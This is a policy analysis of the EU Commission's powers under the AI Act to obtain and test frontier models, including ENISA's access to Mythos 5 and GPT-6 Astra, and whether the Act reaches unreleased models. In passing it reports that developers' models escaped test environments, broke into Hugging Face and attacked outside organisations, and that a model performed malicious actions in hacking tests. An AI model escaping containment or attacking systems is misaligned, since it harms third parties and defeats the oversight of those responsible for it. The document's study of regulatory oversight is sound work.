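ENISA was also one version behind; the Commission confirmed that the agency did not have Mythos 5.1. According to The Next Web, neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. The model's safeguards may therefore have been looser than, stricter than, or the same as those in the versions other partners received.

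OpenAI had moved faster. ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). OpenAI had launched that model for vetted defenders on 10 August, so ENISA got access at most a month after launch, or before it if the agency was an early tester.

OpenAI supplies GPT-5.6-Cyber for authorised security work. The model completed 95.0% of requests in a test of advanced cyber work, such as bypassing a login system, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model on which OpenAI built it, completed 1.5%. A version that refuses so few requests would also be useful to an evaluator, but there is no public sign that OpenAI asked ENISA to judge the model's risks.

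ENISA also got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release by OpenAI on 3 September. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited number of organisations first and to paying customers over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. The Commission gave no date for ENISA's access, so the agency may have started slightly before or after most customers. Notebookcheck reported that Astra "performed a range of malicious actions" when the UK AISI gave it difficult simulated hacking challenges.

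ENISA got Mythos 5 through a voluntary cyber-defence programme, so The Next Web seems wrong to call this access one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was designed to create. The Commission's July plan also separates testing for cyber defence from evaluation under the Act.

### The models compared

The table covers models from April 2026 onwards with some public information about access. The British and American columns cover tests before release. "Not known" means that the answer can't be determined from public information.

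| Model | Release | UK AISI | CAISI | EU body | Timing of EU access | Purpose of EU access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, partners only | Probably tested | Not known | ENISA possibly offered it; no access confirmed | Offer came after release to partners | Cyber defence |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April | Tested, but timing not known | Not known | AI Office offered it; receipt not known | Offer came after release | Cyber defence; Commission also wanted to monitor deployment |
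| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May, vetted users only | Not known | Not known | EU bodies offered it, including the AI Office; receipt not known | Offer came after limited release | Cyber defence; Commission also wanted to monitor deployment |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, partners only | Not known | Not known | ENISA | Three months after release to partners | Cyber defence |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Tested safeguards | US government tested safeguards; CAISI's role not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
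| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August, vetted users only | Not known | Not known | ENISA | By 10 September; exact date not known | Cyber defence |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, partners only | No access, according to the Financial Times | Not known | ENISA had no access on 10 September | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested | Not known | ENISA | By 10 September; exact date not known | Probably cyber defence |
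| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Tested | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

CAISI's column is nearly empty because NIST has said that the centre tests unreleased models but has not listed them. Individual cases tend to become public when a developer writes about them. For example, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. So a lack of named models is poor evidence that a body does no testing. The AI Office differs because the Commission has not said, even in general terms, that the office tests unreleased models.

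### The AI Office and unreleased models

Sioli's testimony establishes that the AI Office did not have access to Mythos Preview up to 6 May. For other models the evidence is indirect, but most of it suggests that the Office lacked access to those too. The Commission publicly confirmed ENISA's access by model name, and after months of criticism that Europe was locked out, it would probably have been glad to announce something similar for the AI Office.

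In its July action plan, the Commission wrote that most of the leading organisations that test models before release were based outside the EU, and that Europe urgently needed some of this expertise. It promised to support a European evaluation capacity in 2027, which would test models independently and produce early warnings of serious risks. The plan's discussion of pre-release evaluation does not mention any model that the AI Office had already tested, although it would have been an obvious place to do so if the office had been doing such tests regularly.

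The AI Office may have had more experience with these models than the public evidence suggests. A regulator that examines a model while supervising a company may keep quiet about it, because the work involves business secrets or could lead to a case. The outcome of OpenAI's offer to the AI Office is not public, so the office may have received GPT-5.5-Cyber without an announcement, though that access would have come after a limited release.

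The period before April 2026 is harder to judge because fewer journalists were asking about European access. The AI Office has published no counterpart to the joint British and American tests of autumn 2024. It probably ran no such tests, though nobody from the Commission appears to have confirmed this for the whole period.

Since September, the AI Office's known work on these models has involved documents. Its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored use of their models, according to Virkkunen, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had first reviewed documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. The replies could tell the office a good deal about tests run by others, but would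 not let it run its own.

According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed a much closer arrangement, with EU safety teams working inside developers' laboratories. These teams could see models long before release, but no developer has publicly agreed to admit them.

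## How the Commission can compel access to a model

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models under Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act. A Commission regulation of July 2026 sets out the detailed procedure. So far, the Commission is publicly known to have used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information.

The Commission's power to order access to a model comes from Article 92, though news reports sometimes trace it to Article 55. Article 55 lists duties that providers of the most advanced models must carry out themselves, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. A company that has met all of these duties may still have to open its model to the Commission.

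### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require it to draw up (RGPD, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). It can also ask for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats this power as the foundation for the others, because the AI Office cannot check compliance without reliable information about what a model can do and how the developer trained it.

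The AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company before requesting information, but it doesn't have to. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information, if the panel justifies its request and the information is necessary for its own work. The panel consists of independent experts, mostly academics, who serve 24-month terms, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

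The Act sets no standard deadline for a reply. Blue Note Logic's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, a guide to the Act's duties, gives the deadline only as "a period specified by the Commission". A company that needs longer can ask for an extension before the deadline, but it must give reasons, and the Commission decides.

A company's reply may include results from its own tests or from outside testers. Article 91 does not let the Commission repeat those tests, so it needs access to the model if it doubts the results.

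### When the Commission can evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. One is to find out whether the provider complies with the Act, which applies to any general-purpose model. The AI Office can use this ground only if the documents and information it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient.

The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only if the model is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. It does not need to have received an unsatisfactory reply or to suspect a breach. The Act provides for this "in particular" after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel, so the AI Office can also investigate without an alert.

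Christoph gives a narrower account, in which the grounds for ordering access are insufficient information or an alert from the panel. He describes the Act's powers as a sequence designed to escalate. The Commission will probably follow that sequence in most cases, but the Act does not require it to when investigating a systemic risk. If a new model turned out to be far more dangerous than its predecessors, the Commission could order access without first requesting information.

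On either ground, the AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. Article 92 sets no deadline for the consultation. It also doesn't require a meeting, so the AI Office could presumably consult the Board in writing. It would have to do so in an urgent case, because the Board rarely meets. The Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 and expects to hold the next in early March, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

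Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue, this time about how the company tested the model, what safeguards it has and how it reduces risks. This gives the company a chance to satisfy the office without handing anything over, and gives the office a better idea of what access to ask for.

The Commission then requests access. It must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and warn the company of the fines for refusing. Under the July regulation, this request is a formal decision. The company can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend it.

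### The access that the Commission can order

Article 92 mentions access through an API, the software connection that customers' programs use, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention the model's weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

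Under Article 2 of that regulation, the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure on which the model runs. It can also ask for internal access, which customers do not get, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is in use. For example, testers could stop a model halfway through a task, alter what it has stored in memory, and see whether it behaves differently. The access can include everything that the company's own employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that.

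The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. Safeguards can impede a test of a model's abilities, so the Commission could probably use this rule to order a copy with the safeguards removed, although the regulation does not mention such copies. Developers often give them to CAISI.

The decision can also set minimum standards for the model's performance, its response time and the volume of requests it can handle. These standards could affect the results considerably, since a company could make its model appear weaker than it is by limiting the Commission's use.

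Developers normally record how people use their models, and during an evaluation those records would reveal the test questions. The Commission can therefore require a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. The developer would then be less likely to notice if somebody misused that access, so it may well resist this requirement for its most dangerous models.

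Companies' one general argument against a very broad order is that the access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission would struggle to explain why it needed a model's weights if it wanted to know only whether ordinary users could get past the safeguards. Asking for the weights would be much easier to justify if the aim was to find out how easily a thief could strip the safeguards out of a stolen copy.

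On paper, these powers go well beyond the British arrangement, but no court has yet considered how far the Commission can take them.

### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can test a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so. It can choose experts through an open call and keep the successful applicants on a standing list, then appoint people from that list later without a new selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's public procurement rules. If it needed experts quickly, it would probably appoint them from the panel or, once it has one, the list.

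Experts must be independent of AI model providers. When the Commission assesses this, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts the expert had with the company under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically disqualify an expert for having such a contract. A strict ban would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, since people usually learn to test unreleased models by working with the companies that make them.

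The company can raise concerns about an expert's independence or qualifications, but it has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the company's evidence proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check that the expert has suitable security procedures or can use somebody else's.

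### The fine for refusing access

Sources disagree about the maximum fine for a company that ignores a request for information or denies access for an evaluation. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, and the maximum for other breaches at 3% or €15 million.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets a single maximum fine, with no lower tier for refusals. The maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The conduct it covers includes failing to comply with a request for information, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and failing to give the Commission access to a model. In each case the company must have acted intentionally or negligently.

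The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which covers other parts of the Act. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists maximum fines of 1% or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities or notified bodies (the organisations that check whether certain products meet EU rules), and 3% or €15 million for providers of general-purpose models.

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. If his lower tier applied, the maximum for refusing access would be about a third of that. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101, so the likely size of a fine is unknown.

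Fines matter because Article 92 depends on the company to provide access and does not empower officials to go in and take a copy of the model. The July regulation mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but only in its rules on time limits. Article 101(1) provides only for fines. A company that kept refusing might therefore face one large fine instead of a daily charge, though the Commission could presumably make a new request and fine it again.

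The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. This period starts again whenever the Commission takes a formal step, such as requesting information or access, inviting the company to a structured dialogue or opening proceedings. Restarts cannot extend the deadline beyond ten years, not counting any time the case is before the EU courts.

### Changes to a model and bans on its sale

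Under Article 93, the Commission can act on what it learns by requiring a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these demands "requests", but ignoring one carries the same maximum fine as refusing access.

The Commission can again hold a structured dialogue before it makes such a request. If the company offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law. A company could promise, for example, to let outside testers examine its next few models. This would give the AI Office much of the access that the British institute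 has by agreement, and the company would face a legal penalty if it broke the promise.

The July regulation adds a faster power. Under Article 5(3), before the Commission opens formal proceedings, it can order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds prima facie (on first appearances) that the company has broken the Act. The regulation does not limit how long the measures can last.

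A refusal to give access might itself count as the breach. The Commission would still have to show an urgent risk of serious damage without having tested the model. It would probably rely on the company's own documents or on tests by another body, such as the UK AISI.

The Commission's power to ban sales of a model has a less secure legal basis than its power to compel access, which is in the Act itself. The Commission adopted the July regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fining cases. A company whose launch was blocked could argue in court that a sales ban is neither an arrangement for evaluations nor a procedural safeguard. Whether the Commission can block or evaluate a model that has never been on the market depends on how the Act treats models before release.

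### From the first letter to a test result

Suppose a company already sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, and researchers report that simple tricks get past its safeguards against cyberattacks. The AI Office suspects that the company did not assess the risk properly. It sends the company a request for information on every test of those safeguards.

The company replies with a summary and a few charts. The AI Office finds this insufficient and invites the company to a structured dialogue. Engineers explain their methods there but cannot produce results for the tricks in question. The AI Office then consults the AI Board, and the Commission appoints two experts from the scientific panel. One had advised a rival developer eight months earlier, so the company objects. The Commission considers the contract, decides it does not affect her independence, and keeps her.

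Next, the Commission adopts its access decision, which orders the company to supply two versions of the model, one with the normal safeguards and one without, and to stop logging the experts' work. The experts try the same set of attacks on both versions. The model without safeguards completes most of the tasks, and the normal version completes nearly as many, so the safeguards make little difference. The AI Office now has its own test result, which Article 92 does not require it to publish.

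If the Commission wants to fine the company, it opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. The company can answer in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can examine the Commission's file under strict confidentiality rules.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company answers the request for information | Commission sets it case by case |
| Structured dialogue | None, and the dialogue is optional |
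| AI Office consults the AI Board | None |
| Commission chooses experts | None |
| Company gives access | Commission sets it in the decision; company must also avoid "undue delay" |
| Experts test the model | None |
| Company answers preliminary findings | Commission sets it, but has to allow at least 21 days |
| Commission imposes a fine | Five years from the conduct, which can extend to ten or more |

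The rules set no fixed length for any step before the test result. The Commission can therefore move quickly by setting a short deadline, as long as it takes proper account of the company's interests and right to be heard. The rules also don't require it to finish while the model is still new.

The first real cases have moved slowly. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into another organisation's systems, and in early December the Commission was still assessing written answers about the incident. At the UK AISI's estimated pace, models' cyber capabilities would have nearly doubled while the Commission was still at the document stage. In the imagined case, the Commission could have saved time by treating the matter as a systemic-risk investigation and ordering access at once.

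### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. He writes that the AI Office had been very cooperative before August, and that in its letters it now assumed companies had used that time to prepare their documents. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

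Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions two days later in an interview with Euractiv. According to *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers protect their models against theft by people or AI, how they monitor the use of their models after release, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how much access they give external evaluators.

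If the question about evaluators covers government testers as well as private ones, the AI Office could learn from the answers what access developers give the UK AISI and CAISI. It could then use those arrangements as a benchmark for its own requests.

Accounts of who received the letters differ. Virkkunen told Euractiv, without naming any companies, that the letters had gone to some developers of the "most advanced" models but not to all providers, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. A week later, the headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) referred to dozens of companies. Both descriptions are probably right, because the Commission had also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Those companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.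 Probably far fewer companies received questions about safety.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request until it follows up with a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar process for these letters: the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company if it still gets no answer. Article 101 makes no such distinction, so a company that ignored the August letter might already have risked a fine. The Commission seems to have chosen a gentler approach than Article 101 requires.

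### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came after their models escaped from test environments. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations.

Some coverage confused the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with the August letters. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name any companies, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Those topics match the August letters. The requests to the two companies were narrower. The Commission asked for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security, according to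 the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel, which had met Virkkunen on 9 October to discuss such incidents, contributed some of the questions.

Before August, Christoph wondered whether the AI Office would send companies routine requests about how they were complying or respond when something went wrong. It did both within two months.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as already investigating the two companies in October. The Commission was investigating them in the everyday sense, but it had not opened formal proceedings. When Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing to open them, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", as Stanciuc reported.

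Formal proceedings would bring the Commission closer to imposing a fine but would not give it any new right to access a model, because the July regulation already lets it order access before proceedings open. Proceedings would also expose a legal dispute over whether the Act's research exemption covers models that escape during testing, which requests for information have so far left unresolved.

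Even if the Commission opens cases this winter, fines may take a long time. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, then opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made other platforms take the law more seriously.

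### Whether the Commission has ever used Article 92

The Commission had probably not ordered access to any model by early December 2026. The best evidence is the spokesperson's word "only", though it covers just OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had the strongest reason to act against those two companies, so it is unlikely to have gone further with any other.

The published summary of the AI Board's November meeting is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It mentions a discussion of AI capabilities and incidents, but no consultation about evaluating a model. However, the AI Office might have consulted the Board in writing, or the Commission might have left a confidential item out of the summary.

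The AI Office was also still working out how deep access should work. On 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work with a company's models, systems and staff for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists topics including what access these evaluators should get, for how long, and when a company could redact or delay their findings. The July regulation already allows the Commission to order the same access that employees have, so the workshop is mostly about how evaluators could use it well.

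ENISA does not appear to have obtained the models it tested in September through a Commission order. The agency got Mythos 5 through Anthropic's voluntary Project Glasswing, after an offer the company made before the Commission could compel access. After that offer, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Less is known about how ENISA got GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had already been offering models to European bodies, and nobody has reported an order from the Commission.

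## Whether the AI Act reaches a model before its release

The Commission can order a company to provide access to a model for testing, but most of the AI Act's rules on models apply only once the company has placed the model on the EU market. Before then, the AI Office receives notices and documents, and it probably cannot insist on testing a wholly new model. But a company can place a model on the market in the legal sense well before launching it to the public.

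### What the AI Office learns without testing a model

The earliest formal notice comes under *Article 52* of the Act, which requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criterion for the most advanced category, or of learning that it will. In most cases the criterion is the threshold of 10^25 operations. In its FAQ on the Act, the Commission says it expects companies to estimate a model's training compute before they start a large training run, so a notification can fall due before the model exists.

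The notification must include information showing that the model meets the criterion, so it may consist of little more than an estimate of computing power. From such an estimate, the AI Office learns that a large model is coming but not what it will be able to do. A company that disputes the classification generally can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers the risks the model would pose without them. If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative once it finds out.

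Not every launch leads to a notification, because the Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run (the first and usually most expensive stage of training) as a single model. A company can therefore train a model further, rename it and advertise it as new without it becoming a new model in law. The Commission acknowledges that telling whether a release is legally a new model may require unpublished technical details.

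Companies that signed the Code of Practice also promised to send the AI Office their Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they manage systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to confirm the Framework within four weeks of its Article 52 notification and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

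The Framework must include two things that would be hard to learn from a finished model. The company must estimate, for risks it divides into tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also describe whether and how governments influence its decisions to develop or release models. An American company that lets the White House review its list of early partners would presumably have to tell the AI Office about that review.

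The most detailed document is the Model Report, which covers one model's risks and what the company did about them. Signatories promise to write it before they place the model on the market, according to the text reproduced by Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*. The AI Office should have the report by the day the model goes on the market. A company can send it up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

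Suppose a company decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model well above the threshold, and starts selling it in the EU on 1 September. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that day, it must confirm its Framework by 12 April, and the AI Office gets a copy within the following week. The Model Report is due on 1 September, or on 22 September with the full extension. The AI Office would therefore know about the model more than five months before launch, but might not see the complete report until three weeks after launch.

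*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, says signatories have to finish their full risk assessment two weeks before placing a model on the market. This is stricter than the Code, which applies the two-week deadline to the Framework. Under the Code, the company has to complete the risk assessment before it places the model on the market, but could do so the day before.

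The Code also requires a signatory to have qualified, independent external evaluators examine the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own staff. It can skip external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, though this exception should rarely apply to a model that is more capable than any before it. It can also skip external evaluation if it searched early and found no suitable evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The signatory chooses the evaluators and is not required to include the AI Office.

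### Who signed the Code

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes. Google and Microsoft signed too. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with dangerous models. The five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI have therefore all accepted that chapter.

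xAI's partial signature matters little here, because the Framework, the Model Report and the rules on external evaluators are all in the chapter it accepted. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and on general documentation.

Meta has the same legal duties as other providers, including notification under Article 52. But it has to persuade the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate, and it has not promised to deliver a Framework or a Model Report by any particular date. The Commission has said it expects companies outside the Code to report proactively too. If Meta did not, the AI Office would have to send it a request for information.

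The Code gives the AI Office dates on which to expect documents from signatories, which is useful to a regulator that can't otherwise see inside a company. It does not let the AI Office run a signatory's model. Signing the Code also does not settle whether a company complies with the AI Act, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Talks between companies and the AI Office

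The AI Office's technical compliance dialogues are working-level talks about how a company assesses and reduces systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, these talks will, if anything, intensify now that the Commission can also use its formal powers.

The Commission encourages companies to cooperate informally with the AI Office while they are still training a model, so that problems come up before the launch and don't delay it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini nevertheless advises its clients to prepare for formal requests, including requests for access to a model, by deciding who will handle them and who will check the answers.

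A company might voluntarily show the AI Office an unreleased model during such talks, much as developers do with the UK AISI. The legal dispute is about what happens if the company refuses.

### Why an unreleased model may be outside the Act

The Commission's power to order access covers general-purpose AI models. The definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a model in a laboratory does not meet the definition, the Commission cannot order access to it, even if the model is dangerous.

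Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activities from the whole Act until the company places the model on the market. This is broader than the definition, which excludes certain models. A company that wants to refuse access needs only one of these exclusions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* cites both to support the view that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

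A third argument rests on the definition of "provider". The Act's duties for general-purpose models, and the fines for breaking them, fall on providers, who by definition have placed a model on the market. A start-up that had never sold anything in Europe could argue that it was not a provider at all. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide other models, so they could claim only that they are not yet providers of the unreleased one.

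The three arguments stop applying once the company places the model on the market, so it matters when that happens. The definition also depends on how the company uses the model. A developer that tests a model but also uses it to handle customer complaints is no longer using it only for research and development.

### Arguments that the Act applies earlier

The duty to notify is the most obvious sign that the Act applies to some models before release. Article 52 refers to a "general-purpose AI model" that may still be in training, and the article would be largely pointless if no such model could exist until release. A developer can answer that lawmakers wrote a special rule to give the Commission some warning. A duty to tell the Commission about a model does not imply a duty to let the Commission use it. This seems a good answer, but it undermines the claim that a model in training can never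 meet the definition.

In the Commission's view, the extra duties for the most advanced models, and not just the duty to notify, apply as soon as a model meets the criterion, and a model can pass the compute threshold during training. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's development as one continuous life cycle that starts with the large pre-training run.

This makes practical sense because one of the extra duties is to protect the model against theft, and a thief can take the weights as easily a month before launch as a month after. A duty that began on launch day would not cover much of the time when the model is most valuable to steal. But guidelines show only how the Commission intends to apply the Act. A court could accept this reasoning and still find that Article 2(8) rules out applying the duties before release.

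Article 55, which contains these extra duties, gives the Commission some support. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The law firm Steptoe notes that a provider must evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. So the Act affects what a company does before release.

A duty that applies before a model's release doesn't necessarily let the Commission check compliance at that stage. A law can require a carmaker to crash-test a new car before selling it without giving the regulator a right to test the prototype. The regulator can examine the records once the car is on sale, and punish the carmaker if it skipped the tests. The Act's rules on models fit this pattern fairly well. After a launch, the Commission can ask how the company evaluated the model beforehand, and it can order access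 to the model if the answers are insufficient.

The research exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer that tries out an unreleased model on live systems can't rely on it. But the Act defines such testing as the temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The definition was written with products such as recruitment software in mind. It covers systems, meaning models with an interface and other parts added, so it would be an awkward basis for ordering access to a model alone.

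On the whole, the case against early access is better for a model that comes from a new pre-training run and has never left the laboratory. The Commission has good arguments that some duties already apply to such a model, but its arguments that it can order the company to hand the model over are much weaker.

If the company already sells an earlier version from the same pre-training run, the Commission's single-model rule treats the unreleased version as part of a model already on the market. The company could then hardly argue that the model as a whole was still in development. It could still argue that its work on the new version was exempt research, but the Commission would have a much stronger case because the model meets the definition and has a provider.

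The same rule sometimes helps companies. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply with the Act until 2 August 2027, and a new version of such a model may inherit that date. The Commission may therefore have to wait until then for some releases, even though they are already on sale. Wilson Sonsini recommends that companies work out which date applies to each of their models and record why.

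### A model used only inside the company

Developers often use a model internally for some time before anyone else gets it, and may never release it. In the Commission's view, internal use counts as placing a model on the market "at least" when the model is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU, or when its use affects the rights of people there.

A model that checks every answer an AI company gives its European customers would probably meet the first test. One that sorts job applications at the company's Dublin office would meet the second. A model that only helps researchers in San Francisco design its successor probably meets neither, though the words "at least" allow the Commission to add other situations later.

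That company might also claim the exemption in Article 2(6) for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The claim would be difficult to make for a general model that the company meant to sell, or that its lawyers and accountants also used. It would be stronger for a model built only to do AI research, but it is not obvious that a company's commercial research counts as "scientific".

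Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, has published a summary of a legal memorandum whose interpretation would bring far more internal use under the Act. On this reading, the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system, whether to customers or to its own staff. It can also apply when a system runs abroad but people in the EU, including the developer's own employees, use what it produces. Article 2(8) would protect research and testing only until the company starts using the system internally.

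The argument is plausible, but it is mainly about AI systems. The Act has a separate term, "putting into service", for the first use of a system, which can happen without a sale. The Act's rules for models depend on the model being placed on the market. A court could therefore agree that a laboratory's internal coding assistant was a system under the Act and still find that the Commission had no right to test the model inside it.

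The AI Office would also have to find out about the internal use. It learns from the notification that a large model is in training, and the Framework has to take into account models that a signatory is using as well as those it sells. Neither would necessarily reveal that an unreleased model had begun to handle European customers' data. The AI Office could ask, but a company that thought the Act did not apply to the model might refuse to answer for the same reason it would refuse access.

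### A closed preview for chosen partners

Some commentators concluded that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview outside the Act by giving it only to the partners in Project Glasswing. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, wrote in an opinion piece for CEPA, an American think tank, that Anthropic "may avoid" the Act's scope by keeping Mythos in a closed research preview. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the research exemption if it needed to, and that Glasswing was unlikely to count as testing in real-world conditions.

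The AI Act may reach a model before its public release, because the Act's definition of "placing on the market" does not require payment, a public launch or a minimum number of customers. If a company gives a model to one bank in Frankfurt as part of its business, it has probably placed the model on the market.

Glasswing is also hard to describe as research on the model. The partners used Mythos for cyber defence, which is what a customer would buy it for. Anthropic no doubt learned something about the model from their experience, but companies also learn from paying customers.

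Where the partners used the model matters more. A preview confined to offices in the United States would not put a model on the EU market. It is not public whether any of the first partners ran Mythos Preview in Europe, so it is impossible to say whether the model was on the EU market in April 2026. Laura Caroli's explanation that it was not on the market may well be correct, but that the preview was closed does not prove this.

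The argument for exemption was weaker by the autumn, when Project Glasswing had spread well beyond the United States and ENISA was using Mythos 5. Anthropic could argue that helping a public body with cyber defence is not a commercial activity, but this would be harder to argue for any European companies in the same programme.

Mythos 5 is also connected to the EU market through Fable 5, its more restricted public version. If both come from one pre-training run, the Commission would regard them as a single model, which entered the EU market when Anthropic first sold Fable 5 there. The Commission could then have ordered access to Mythos 5 from August onwards, even if no European partner had ever used it.

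### A model withheld from the EU but sold elsewhere

A developer could also sell a model in the United States and Asia and block European customers. The Act's rules on models apply to companies that place them on the EU market, wherever those companies are based, according to a separate European Commission Q&A. The rules would not cover a company that really kept its model out of the EU, and the Commission would have no clear right to test the model, even if millions of people elsewhere were using it.

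The block has to work in practice. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) stresses the Act's wide reach outside Europe and points to Commission guidance on the limits of relying on terms of use. That guidance concerns high-risk AI systems, but the same problem arises with models. A company that forbade EU use in its terms but kept accepting payments from French customers would be poorly protected.

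CMS raises the harder question of whether the Act applies if somebody uses a blocked model to attack computers in the EU. The Act does cover some foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and an attack on a hospital in Munich would do the same harm whether or not the model was sold in Germany. But this rule, too, covers systems rather than models, and it is hard to argue that the victim of an attack "uses" a model's output. The Commission would probably do better to get information about the model from the UK AISI or CAISI.

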